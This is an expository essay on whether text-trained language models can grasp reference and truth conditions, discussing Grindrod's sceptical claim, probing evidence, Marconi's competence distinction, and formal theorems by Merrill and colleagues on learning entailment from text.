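# Whether language models have access to what words refer to and what makes sentences true

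## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers often train it further, on people's ratings of its answers, on images or on particular tasks, and the resulting system can answer questions or hold a conversation in fluent prose. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what, if anything, such a system's words mean. Much of the disagreement is about how words relate to the things they stand for, and how sentences relate to the situations that would make them true.

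In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) formulates one sceptical claim roughly like this. A model may register that "queen" has something feminine about it, and even that "x is a queen" entails "x is not a king", but it can relate words only to other words. It cannot register that words are related to sets of objects, or that sentences are related to states of affairs.

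Grindrod states the claim on the sceptic's behalf, but he concludes that the outputs of language models are meaningful, largely because the models depend on a language that people already share. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree with the sceptic about the outputs, but for a different reason. They argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. The claim Grindrod formulates starts from what a model could possibly learn from text and needs no premise about intentions.

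### What a model learns from

Training starts with a very large collection of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next; after "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. The training program then compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the resulting "base model" as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. A second stage, posttraining, turns it into a chatbot using sample conversations and people's rankings of answers.

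The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Successive layers revise the vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a passage about rivers than in one about loans.

In the first instance, text contains only information about which words occur near which others, and in what order. An older technique represented words by counting these occurrences, so one number in the vector for "dog" might be how often "dog" occurs near "bark". Neural networks learn their numbers instead of counting, but Grindrod points out that in pretraining they too have only the distribution of words to go on. Both techniques rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's distribution across a body of text can represent its meaning. Grindrod treats it as a hypothesis to test by its results and thinks that the success of language models partly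 vindicates it.

Many current systems take in more than prose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "LLM" (large language model) for systems that also process images, computer code and commands to software tools. The sceptical claim is strongest for a model trained only on text.

### John's cats

The terms in the claim have fairly exact definitions, and a small example from *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) illustrates them all. The sentence is "John has at least two cats". Suppose John can have only zero, one, two or three cats, and call these possibilities w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃. Each is a simplified possible world. A possible world is a complete way things could be, but these specify only the number of John's cats.

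Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, or set of things, that it stands for. "John" stands for a certain man and "cat" for the set of cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) explains reference through its effect on truth. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but it becomes false if "John McCain" replaces "Barack Obama". Only the names differ, so something about them must explain the change, and the obvious candidate is that they stand for different men.

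A sentence's truth value is whether it is true. If John has three cats, then w₃ is the actual world and the sentence is true. Its truth conditions are the possible situations in which it would be true, here the set {w₂, w₃}. A person can know either without the other. Someone who has never met John can know which of the four worlds would make the sentence true without knowing which one is actual. Someone who speaks no Hungarian may learn from a reliable friend that a Hungarian sentence is true and still be unable to say what would have made it false.

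Truth conditions look more like meaning than truth values or reference in the actual world do. On the truth-conditional approach, as Carston's *Truth-conditional semantics* summarises it, a competent speaker knows how the world would have to be for any given sentence to be true. Truth values are too coarse to serve as meanings. Mary may believe that Obama was president of the United States and have no view on whether John Key was prime minister of New Zealand, although both things are true. If a sentence's meaning were just its truth value, it would be hard to explain how she could believe one and not the other. Reference in the actual world is also too coarse. The encyclopedia entry borrows a case from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which the animals with hearts happen to be exactly the animals with kidneys. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" then pick out the same set but differ in meaning,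 because in some other possible worlds an animal has a heart and no kidneys.

Entailment can be defined in terms of truth conditions. Sentence x entails sentence y when y is true in every possible world where x is true. In set terms, the worlds where x is true are a subset of the worlds where y is true.

| Sentence | Worlds in which it is true |
|---|---|
| John has at least one cat | w₁, w₂, w₃ |
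| John has at least two cats | w₂, w₃ |
| John has exactly three cats | w₃ |
| John has no cats | w₀ |

"At least two" entails "at least one", since w₂ and w₃ both appear in the top row. The reverse fails because w₁ is in the top row but not in the row for "at least two". "At least two" and "no cats" share no world, so each entails the negation of the other, just as with queens and kings. None of these comparisons depends on how many cats John actually has. Anyone who has the right-hand column can read the entailments off it. The sceptic claims, in effect, that a model might acquire the entailments without ever acquiring the column.

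### Hidden variables

Grindrod first answers two simpler arguments for scepticism. One is that developers train a model merely to predict missing words, so the model must have no access to what the words mean. He replies that vectors learned this way are useful for a wide range of meaning-related tasks that go well beyond prediction. The sceptical argument treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does, a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". It also leaves out posttraining, which optimises the model for something other than predicting the next token.

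The other argument is that a model has no access to semantic properties because its data is raw text, which shows only how words are distributed, and distributional properties are not semantic properties. Grindrod attributes a version of this argument to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who wrote in 2020 that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" because it uses only form. He thinks the inference is too quick. Statistical analysis is often used to find latent or hidden variables, which are not recorded in the data but explain patterns in it. Some of the hidden variables behind a body of text may be semantic properties.

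He offers two pieces of evidence. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found in 2013 that in a space of word vectors, "man" lies in roughly the same direction and at the same distance from "woman" as "king" does from "queen". The space encoded something like gender, although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. The second piece of evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activations. In 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick used probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, and recovered properties that were not explicit in its training text: parts of speech, grammatical constituents, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and co-reference (whether two expressions pick out the same thing).

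This seems right as a reply to the argument from data. Even if the data contain only distributions, it does not follow that the model has learned only distributions.

These findings count much less against the claim about words and things, because a sceptic can accept all of them. Gender, grammatical role and co-reference sort expressions or link them to one another. The direction that separates "king" from "queen" also separates "man" from "woman", which is a fact about four words. Researchers who call the direction "feminine" are interpreting it, and they already know which people the words apply to. Even co-reference requires only that "Mischa" and a later "he" be linked, whoever Mischa is.

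Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that assigns meanings to sentences by logical rules, faced the same problem long before language models existed. Gasparri, in *Lexical Meaning in Truth-Conditional Semantics*, notes that the standard procedure predicts that "cat" will stand for a set of things but gives no way of knowing that it will be the set of cats. A theory can add rules that connect words, such as that no bachelor is married, but the linguist Barbara Partee argued in 1981 that such rules exclude some wrong interpretations without narrowing them down to the intended one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning*, she held that this requires some "language-to-world grounding", where grounding is whatever connects a representation to the things it is about. John Searle's Chinese room and Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem raise the same problem,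 and Grindrod presents the claim about language models as their descendant.

A thought experiment of Grindrod's also helps the sceptic, although he uses it for another purpose. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions stand for nothing, and a model trained on a great deal of text in it. The model would plausibly become very good at predicting that text, so good prediction does not guarantee that there are any relations between words and things for the model to pick up.

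The thought experiment has a limit, however. Ordinary text is unlike text in an uninterpreted language, in that people wrote it in response to how they took the world to be. Merrill and colleagues give this difference a mathematical form. A speaker has a belief about which world is actual, w, and chooses what to say in the light of it. The training data mix the output of speakers with many different beliefs, so that the probability of a text z is an average over worlds:

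p(z) = Σ p(w) · p(z | w), with the sum running over all worlds w.

Here p(w) is the probability that a contributor to the data believes w is actual, and p(z | w) is the probability that such a contributor would write z. Suppose that speakers are evenly divided among the four beliefs about John, and that those who believe w₂ or w₃ say "John has at least two cats" a tenth of the time, while the others never say it. The sentence has an overall probability of 0.05. The model has evidence about this total but does not observe the four terms that add up to it. The total would also be 0.05 if only the w₂ speakers said the sentence, and said it a fifth of the time.

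So the world, or rather the speaker's belief about it, is itself a hidden variable. The frequency of one sentence cannot reveal it, but the frequencies of many sentences together might narrow it down considerably. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist, made a similar argument in 2022. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains his idea with a series of numbers. Someone predicting how a person will continue 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 does better to encode "the primes" than to memorise the list. Similarly, a model that must predict many descriptions of physical scenes may do best to represent whatever would generate such descriptions, perhaps including some causality and intuitive physics.

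This leaves the sceptic's claim neither refuted nor proven. The hidden variables in Grindrod's examples are all linguistic, but nothing in the method limits it to linguistic variables, and "cannot" is a strong word for a claim that rests on what learners have been shown to recover so far.

### Relating words to words and applying them to things

The philosopher Diego Marconi drew a distinction in 1997 that clarifies the sceptic's concession. He divided competence with a word into inferential and referential competence. Inferential competence is the ability to relate words to one another, for example by giving a definition, finding a synonym, or concluding from "x is an apple" that x is a fruit. Referential competence is the ability to apply words to things. A post on the Brains blog about his book, *Lexical Competence*, divides referential competence into naming (saying "apple" when an apple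 is there) and application (picking out an apple on hearing "apple").

Most people have both abilities, in proportions that vary by word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on word meaning contrasts a zoologist, who can infer a great deal from "manatee", with a layperson who has lived among manatees and may be better than a bookish scientist at spotting one. Brain damage can impair one ability while largely sparing the other. Heilman and colleagues described in 1976 a stroke patient who could do no task that required inferential processing, yet could name 23 of 25 common objects on sight. More often, patients struggle to name what they see while their inferences remain more or less intact.

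The analogy between a text-only model and an extreme case of that more common pattern supports less than it appears to. According to the encyclopedia entry, the clinical evidence separates inference from naming by sight, but perhaps not from referential ability in general. The patients also learned their words before the damage, in a world full of visible objects. Their cases suggest that inferential competence can survive without the ability to name things, but they don't show whether it can arise without that ability.

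Language models' inferential competence is less controversial than their referential competence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* cites their skill at definitions, paraphrases and summaries, and their results on tests of inference between sentences. This limits Grindrod's reply to the argument from the training task, because tasks with text as input and output mostly test inferential competence, and the more careful sceptic already expects models to succeed at them. A model with no camera or arm cannot attempt referential tasks such as calling a furry animal "cat" or obeying "bring me the hammer".

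That inability does not settle the sceptic's claim, because referential competence is a skill and reference is a relation. A person today who could not pick Aristotle out of a crowd still refers to him by using his name. The blog post counts it as a merit of Marconi's approach that the skill is easier to observe than the relation, but a test of the skill may reveal little about the relation.

### Three readings of "access"

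Grindrod's sceptic says in a single paragraph both that models have "no access" to referential properties and that they cannot be "sensitive to the fact" that words are related to objects, which are different claims. "Access" could mean at least three things, and a model might have one without another.

The least demanding standard can be called *having reference*, which means that the words a model produces stand for things in the world. For example, if a model summarises a letter from John's sister and writes "John has at least two cats", the question is whether "John" in the summary stands for her brother. A printed book meets this standard without any internal states, since the names in it stand for people, so looking inside the model may be irrelevant. Grindrod, following Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, observes that if externalism is true, meaning depends partly on history and surroundings,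 so inspecting a system's inner workings may not decide whether its words are meaningful.

To judge whether a model has reference, we need the history of the words and a metasemantics, which is a theory of what gives a word or an internal state its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theories of meaning compares this to the study of table manners. An anthropologist can describe a community's rules, or can ask what it is about the community that makes those its rules. Metasemantics is the second kind of inquiry, applied to meaning. Experiments on models are relevant only if the theory requires something of the model itself, and not just an unbroken chain of use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's theory does, because it requires intentions. The view in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also does, in a different way. On that view, models could acquire a derivative kind of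 reference only because human practice has left traces in language and training turns those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

A model *tracks* what words are about, or what makes sentences true, if its internal states vary with those things. If a story has John adopt two kittens and later give one away, a model that tracks the situation will end up in a different state than if he had kept both. The situation is the one in the story, so tracking it requires no contact with a real John. Tracking whether a sentence is actually true is a further ability, and evidence that a model has one of these abilities is not automatically evidence that it has the other.

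Experiments can tell us more about tracking than about the other readings. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for it. The internal state must carry information about the feature, which researchers can check with a probe, and the model must use that information, which they can check by altering the state and observing the output. Their example is grammatical number. If a probe can read "plural" from the activations, and erasing that information makes the model choose the wrong verb form, then the model was relying on it. John's kittens are a harder case because any change in the story also changes its wording, so an experimenter has to show that the state follows the number of kittens across stories that use quite different words. Mathematical proofs about text also bear on tracking, but less directly, because they can show that the information is there for an ideal learner but not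 whether an actual model finds it.

A state that passes both tests may still not represent anything. A representation can be mistaken, so it needs a standard of correctness, and Millière and Buckner hold that probes and interventions cannot supply one by themselves. That requires a theory of what the state is supposed to carry information about.

*Recognising* means that the model represents the fact that words stand for things and that the world makes sentences true or false. Taken literally, Grindrod's phrase about being sensitive to the fact that such relations hold describes recognising. This is a demanding standard, and even a young child may not meet it. A two-year-old who fetches the cat when someone says "cat" is using the word for the animal, but it is far from obvious that the child has any thought about the relation between the two. If models lack only recognition, they may be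 no worse off than the child.

Evidence about recognising is hard to get. A model can give a competent account of what reference is, but its training text may well have included dictionaries and works on the philosophy of language, so the account may show only inferential competence with the word "refer". A better test would change what a word refers to and leave the facts alone. For example, a user could say that John has three cats and no dogs, stipulate that "cat" will now stand for dogs, and ask whether the sentence "John has at least two cats" is true. A model that distinguishes words from things should change its verdict on the sentence but not its account of which animals John has. A sceptic could still attribute success to the many texts in which people stipulate what a word will mean and then reason accordingly.

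## Proofs about what text reveals of entailment

The sceptic concedes that a model might learn from text which sentences entail which. Even this is not obvious, because nobody marks the entailments in a training corpus and the model never sees the situation a writer had in mind. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved in 2022 that, under certain assumptions about speakers, the probabilities of texts contain the information needed to tell which sentences entail which. A year earlier, in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues had proved that a learner with a different kind of evidence must sometimes fail, but the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

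### Speakers who pick true sentences at random

To derive more from their average over worlds, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen have to specify how a writer's beliefs affect what they write. Their simplest writer is a "uniformly truthful" speaker, who repeatedly picks a sentence at random from the same list, which contains every sentence that is true in the world they believe in. The list includes an end marker, written here as "stop", which counts as true in every world. The text ends when the speaker picks it.

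According to their Theorem 1, a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. So a learner with the exact probabilities can tell whether x entails y by checking whether texts begin with x and then y as often as they begin with x twice.

The proof is short. Let N(w) be the number of sentences that are true in world w. A speaker who believes w picks any given true sentence with probability 1/N(w). This speaker therefore begins with x and then y with probability 1/N(w)² if both are true in w, and never does so otherwise. The same speaker begins with x twice with probability 1/N(w)² whenever x is true in w, whether or not y is. Subtracting one average from the other gives:

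p(xx) − p(xy) = Σ p(w) / N(w)², with the sum running over the worlds where x is true and y is false.

Every term in the sum is positive, so the terms cannot cancel. The difference is zero only if there are no worlds where x is true and y is false, which is the definition of entailment.

Suppose again that speakers are evenly divided among the four beliefs about John's cats, and that the language has only three sentences: a ("John has at least one cat"), b ("John has at least two cats") and stop. The quarter of speakers who believe w₁, for instance, choose between a and stop with equal probability each time. Their first two sentences are both a with probability 1/4, so they contribute 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 to p(aa).

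| World the speaker believes in | True sentences | Contribution to p(aa) | Contribution to each of p(ab), p(ba) and p(bb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | stop | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ | a, stop | 1/16 | 0 |
| w₂ | a, b, stop | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| w₃ | a, b, stop | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Total | | 17/144 | 1/18 |

Since p(ba) and p(bb) are both 1/18, b entails a. But a does not entail b, because p(ab) is 1/18 while p(aa) is 17/144, about twice as large. The gap of 1/16 comes entirely from speakers who believe w₁. They think John has exactly one cat, so they may say a twice but never say b. The learner can detect from the gap that some speakers accept a and reject b, even without a list of worlds or a label for w₁.

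The speakers do not have to be right about John. If he had no cats and three quarters of the speakers were mistaken, the probabilities would be the same. The learner recovers a relation between sentences, with no information about which world is actual.

The sum covers only worlds that some speaker believes in. If every contributor to the corpus took it for granted that animals with hearts have kidneys, "Rex has a heart" would pass the test for entailing "Rex has a kidney", even though Quine's example depends on the first sentence not entailing the second. The test cannot distinguish between what follows from the meanings of the words and what everybody happens to believe. The paper's definition for infinitely many worlds includes this limit, since x "almost surely" entails y if the worlds that would be counterexamples have a total probability of zero.

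The other assumption is that speakers are truthful. Imagine a community whose members pick only sentences they believe to be false. They begin a text with x and then y when both are false, and with x twice when x is false. These two openings are equally probable when y is false whenever x is false, which means that y entails x, so the test gives every entailment backwards. A text by these liars is indistinguishable from a text by honest speakers who use each sentence to mean its negation, so the learner could not determine from any amount of text which community wrote it. The learner has to assume from the start that people mostly say what they believe, which is reasonable but cannot be learned from the text.

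### Speakers who weigh information against cost

Nobody talks like a uniformly truthful speaker, who is as likely to repeat a sentence as to add something new. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people who are cooperating in a conversation try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen turn this into a formula. A "Gricean" speaker who believes w and has already said x goes on to say y with a probability proportional to

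exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

Here I(y | x; w) is the information that y would give a listener who has already heard x. It is zero if y adds nothing, positive if y is true and new, and negative if y is false. The parameter α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative, and c(y) is the effort of saying y, which is greater for longer sentences.

The simple test fails for these speakers because a sentence may now be rare just because it is long. Theorem 2 corrects for this. According to the theorem as the authors first published it, x entails y exactly when

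p(xy) / p(x stop) = p(yy) / p(y stop).

The right-hand side isolates the cost of y. Someone who has just said y conveys nothing by repeating it or by stopping, so the two options differ only in cost, and the ratio is exp(c(stop) − c(y)). The left-hand side is the corresponding ratio after x. If x entails y, y is again redundant, so only the costs differ and the two sides are equal. For instance, someone who has said that John has at least two cats has as little reason to add that he has at least one as to repeat the original sentence, apart from any difference in length. A learner who already knew the costs could compare the left-hand side with exp(c(stop) − c(y)) directly.

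This argument shows that entailment implies equality. The argument from equality back to entailment has a gap, because the two sides can also be equal when y nearly contradicts x, meaning that the probability of both being true is small. The authors later published an erratum, which *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) restates.

The published proof shows that two averages over worlds are equal and concludes that the quantities being averaged are equal in every world. This step is valid for uniformly truthful speakers, because all the differences have the same sign. But Gricean speakers who believe y are especially likely to say it, because it is news, while those who disbelieve y avoid saying it, so the differences have opposite signs and can cancel.

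Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that when "John has a tortoise" is redundant, speakers are a tenth as likely to say it as to stop, because saying it takes some effort. A hundred speakers have just said "John has a pet". Ninety of them think he has no tortoise, and of these, 45 stop and 45 say something else. The other ten think he has one, which would be news to the listener, so five say it and five stop. In total, five speakers add "John has a tortoise" and fifty stop. This ratio of one to ten is the same as for a redundant sentence, so by the test, "John has a pet" entails "John has a tortoise".

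After the erratum, the test still works in one direction. If the two sides differ, x does not entail y. If they are equal, x may entail y or nearly rule it out. A person would seldom confuse these cases, but someone with only the score cannot tell them apart. This may matter little in most practical uses, since one can choose sentence pairs that are unlikely to be near contradictions, but it does matter for the original theorem, which claimed that entailment and a relation between probabilities are the same thing.

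Real people also repeat themselves, which a Gricean speaker would hardly ever do. Merrill and colleagues (2024) extend the result to speakers who allow for the chance that a listener misses a sentence. To do this, they repeat x several times before y and adjust the right-hand side to match. If a listener misses any one sentence a tenth of the time, the chance of missing three repetitions in a row is one in a thousand. As the number of repetitions grows, the score converges exponentially fast to the score for ordinary Gricean speakers. The extension covers repetition meant to be heard, but people also restate things to sum up or explain an argument, and tests on trained models suggest that this matters.

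Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also prove a more general theorem that does not depend on Grice. It applies to any relation between meanings, such as entailment, and any account of how meanings influence what speakers write. The theorem assumes that whenever two ways of assigning meanings to sentences disagree about the relation, at least one text is more probable under one than under the other. Given this assumption, some rule recovers the relation from the probabilities of texts. They consider it uncontroversial that meaning affects what people say, and conclude that an ideal language model fully encodes all such relations.

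This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof shows that a rule exists without providing one or guaranteeing that any computer could carry it out. The theorem also takes the speakers' habits as fixed. It covers a community of liars if the learner knows they are liars, but not if the learner has to work out from the text both what the sentences mean and whether the speakers are honest.

### How much text the test needs

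An ideal language model has the exact probability of every possible text. A real learner has to estimate the probabilities, and the simplest method is to count. Long sentences are so rare that most of them never occur in any corpus, so Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculated how many training sentences would guarantee a usable score from counts alone. Their estimate is

n = 128 · 21^(ℓ+1) / (δ · ε²),

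where ℓ is the number of words in a sentence, ε is the error they allow in the logarithm of the ratio, and δ is roughly the risk of a larger error. They set ε to 1 and δ to 0.1. The 21 comes from the performance of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, which was about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely words. Each extra word in the sentences therefore multiplies the amount of text by 21. For four-word sentences the estimate is about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. For ten-word sentences it is about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much.

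These figures may well be too low. The test compares pairs of sentences, and the proof starts by counting the words in both, but the final formula counts the words in only one. Counting both would raise the estimate for four-word sentences to about 10¹⁶. But the formula gives an amount of text that is certain to be enough under the paper's assumptions, and less might be enough. Either way, nobody could work out the entailments between ordinary sentences from a table of frequencies.

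Language models do not keep such a table. They can assign a sensible probability to a sentence they have never encountered, which might avoid the problem. The authors doubt this, because training rewards accuracy on typical text, while the test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. This almost never happens, so a model could get p(yy) badly wrong and still predict ordinary text very well.

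They did show that the method works on a very small scale. They simulated Gricean speakers in a universe of three worlds, with seven possible utterances, each true in a different combination of one or more worlds. The utterance true in all three worlds also marked the end of a text. They generated corpora ranging from two texts to ten million. On each corpus, they trained one model that counted whole texts and a trigram model that predicted each utterance from the previous two. They then computed the score for about 1.1 million pairs of texts of up to six utterances.

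With enough data, entailed pairs scored on average much closer than other pairs to zero, the value the theorem predicts for entailment. Longer texts needed larger corpora. Given the same data, the trigram model separated the two kinds of pair better than the counting model did, and its scores depended less on text length. So a learner that generalises, even crudely, can need much less text than the estimates for counting suggest. But the speakers in the simulation followed the theory exactly, and the language was tiny. The paper says that standard training on real text would probably not produce models that pass the test without an infeasible amount of data.

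### Learning a programming language from its tests

The 2021 paper came out of a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, the linguists who argued that form alone cannot teach meaning. They imagined a system that reads a great deal of code in some programming language but never sees a program run, and asked whether it could learn what the programs do. One reply is that programmers test their code with assertions such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, which stops the program with an error unless the two values match. Programmers usually write assertions that hold, so the code contains evidence about what its expressions evaluate to. Sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" provide similar evidence in natural language, because people are more likely to write them if the two descriptions refer to the same cat.

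Merrill and colleagues ask how much a learner could learn from this evidence if given as much of it as possible. The learner can choose any two expressions and any surrounding code, and finds out whether the two expressions have the same value there. Merrill and colleagues call this an assertion query. They suppose that a perfect learner with unlimited code would, in effect, have the answers to all such queries.

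The learner must "emulate" the meanings using two programs. The emulator turns each expression into a representation and can make queries to do so. The comparer, which cannot make queries, receives two representations and the surrounding code, and must determine whether the two expressions have the same value there. Both programs must finish in finite time, and the comparer must always be right. Because the language is not known in advance, the same two programs must work for every language in some class of candidates.

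Whether this is possible depends partly on a property called strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic has this property, since "2+6" is 8 in any calculation. Python lacks it because the value of `x + 6` depends on what an earlier line assigned to `x`, and English lacks it because "he" refers to different people in different texts.

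Emulation is always possible for strongly transparent languages, and the proof gives a method. The method lists all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent an expression, it queries each string in turn until it finds one with the same value as the expression, then returns that string's position in the list. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value, because the search stops at the first string with that value. Since values never depend on the surroundings, the comparer only has to check whether the numbers are equal.

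For arithmetic, suppose the list begins with the empty string at position 0, followed by the digits "0", "1", "2" and so on. The expressions "2+2" and "1+3" both first match the string "4", at position 5, so both get the number 5. The emulator correctly groups the two expressions together, but the number it gives them depends on how the list happens to be ordered.

The result extends to any other relation between meanings, including entailment, if the queries are about that relation. For each expression, the emulator stores a table of how it relates to every string up to its own place on the list, because a single number is no longer enough. For any two expressions, the table for the later one contains the answer. These tables grow exponentially with the length of the expression, so the proof is about what is possible in principle and does not describe a practical learner.

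### A limit that no finite set of queries reveals

For languages in general, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of very simple languages based on Python. Every program defines a function, `leq()`, that checks whether a number n is less than a limit M, and then prints either `leq()` or the word `True`. The number n is written out in the program, but the learner never sees the value of M, which is fixed for each language and infinite in one of them. To emulate a language in this family, the learner must be able to tell, for every n, whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

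Suppose that M is infinite. The emulator has to finish at some point, so it can try only finitely many values of n. Say that it stops at n = 10, having found that `leq()` and `True` match every time. If M were 11 instead, the emulator would get the same answers, because all the numbers up to 10 are less than 11. It would therefore make the same queries and end up with the same representations, and the comparer would give the same verdict for both languages at n = 11. That verdict must be wrong for one of them, because 11 is less than infinity but not less than 11. More queries do not help, since an emulator that stops at a million cannot distinguish an infinite M from an M of 1,000,001.

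The authors suggest an English version, in which a text says that there is a number greater than eleven but doesn't name it. They compare the hidden limit to a cryptographic key, since only someone who has it can work out all the values.

Strong transparency is sufficient for emulation but not necessary. If the learner knows that M is 11, emulation is possible even though the value of `leq()` still depends on the surrounding code, because the value of n does. The proof therefore depends both on expressions whose values change with context, as those of pronouns do, and on an endless supply of candidate languages, some of which will agree on any given finite set of queries.

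The standard is also strict. An emulator fails if the comparer gives even one wrong verdict, including for numbers that no programmer will ever use. If n has an upper bound, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range in which it might lie, which takes about twenty queries for numbers up to a million. The authors acknowledge that their definition leaves no room for errors of performance, and they leave an approximate version to future work.

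A programmer who could run the programs but could not look up M would face the same problem. Each run would reveal the answer for one value of n, as an assertion query does, and no finite number of runs would distinguish a very large limit from no limit. The problem therefore has little to do with learning from text as such. The theorem is a version of the old problem that finitely many observations always fit more than one general rule. A sceptic who thinks that models lack something that people have would need to explain why people are better off here. One possible answer is that somebody could tell a person what M is, but somebody could also write it in a text.

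### Whether the positive and negative results conflict

The positive results in both papers depend on sentences or expressions having fixed values. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen assign each sentence a single set of worlds in which it is true, regardless of what comes before it in the text. "He has two cats" has no such set until "he" refers to a particular person. The negative theorem of 2021 concerns languages in which values change with context, so it does not contradict the theorems of 2022.

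The learners also have different evidence. The ideal model in the 2022 paper has the probability of every text, an infinite amount of information, and the test for a pair of sentences uses the probabilities for that pair. The 2021 emulator must build its representations from finitely many yes-or-no answers and then handle contexts it has never queried. This gives the ideal model a great advantage. If the emulator's queries stop at n = 10, for example, it has to guess what happens at n = 11, while the ideal model already has the probabilities of texts about n = 11.

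The same difference explains why a mixture of authors is a serious obstacle for a learner that has only yes-or-no answers, but is the normal case in the 2022 theorems. In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues consider a corpus by authors who believe in different worlds, and suppose that an assertion query returns "same" if at least one author would agree. They show that even infinitely many queries may then leave the meanings undetermined. For example, suppose two authors both think that John has no cats. In one version, neither thinks he has a dog, and in another, the second author thinks he has one. A query comparing "John has a cat" and "John has a dog" returns "same" in both versions, because the first author considers both sentences false, so the second author's disagreement stays hidden. Frequencies would reveal it, since somebody writes "John has a dog" in only one of the two versions.

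The appendix also covers a single author who is unsure which world is actual and asserts that two sentences are equivalent only if they agree in every world the author considers possible. The paper claims that its main results carry over, but the proof is mistaken because it reduces the meaning of a sentence to whether it is true in all of those worlds. Suppose the author thinks that John has either one cat or two. "John has exactly one cat" and "John has exactly two cats" are each false in one of these worlds, so the proof assigns them the same meaning, but the author would never assert that they are equivalent. Comparing the sentences world by world repairs the argument and is closer to what philosophers mean by truth conditions.

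The kind of representation a successful emulator has matters even more for the sceptic's claim. Its representations are the same when the meanings are the same, or stand in the right relation when the meanings do. In the arithmetic example, nothing about the representation 5 connects it with the number four rather than with anything else. Merrill and colleagues accept this. They write that if understanding means identifying which object in the world an expression stands for, a system without grounding cannot do it "in a direct sense". They ask only whether it could emulate understanding.

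Their notion of truth conditions is also thinner than the usual one, because the truth value of a sentence depends only on the text around it. The referent of "the dog" has to come from the surrounding words, and a sentence containing it cannot be true in one state of the world and false in another if those words stay the same. This is realistic for a program that takes no outside input, but for English it leaves out the dependence on the world that truth conditions are supposed to capture. The 2022 theorems do include worlds, but the learner's test returns only entailments, and a pattern of entailments may not determine what the sentences are about.

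### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Two more recent results set limits on what any system can do with words. *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (2025) applies the method of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to grounding. Suppose the symbols of a consistent formal system get their meaning from a fixed, finite set of initial experiences. According to the paper, if the system can express the property "this set of experiences can ground this sentence", it can prove at least one sentence that the set cannot ground. The paper's proposed remedy is to keep adding experiences to the set.

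This argument has little bearing on language models in particular, because it would apply equally to a robot with cameras if the robot's stock of experiences were finite and fixed. The ungrounded sentence in the argument is also unusual, since it is built from the system's own notion of grounding, and so the argument does not settle whether a word like "cat" is grounded.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, start from how people use language in particular situations. They treat a use of language as involving a meaning that the speaker intends, a context outside the text and an utterance. They then prove upper limits on how often any method could recover the intended meaning from the utterance alone. The limits depend on how much uncertainty about the meaning remains once one has the utterance. Part of this uncertainty would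 disappear if one also knew the context, and part would remain regardless. In the notation of information theory, with M for the meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, the standard way to split it is

H(M | U) = I(M ; C | U) + H(M | U, C).

The left-hand side is the uncertainty that the utterance leaves about the meaning. The first term on the right is the part that the context would resolve, and the last term is the part that would remain even with the context. These quantities depend on the language and its speakers, so a better language model or more training text cannot change them. Cheng and Cotterell support the theory with experiments on artificial languages, on references to colours, and on Mandarin, where speakers often leave out a pronoun and let the listener infer who they mean. If a Mandarin speaker says only "came", and is equally likely to mean John or his sister,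 no method given only the utterance can be right more than half the time.

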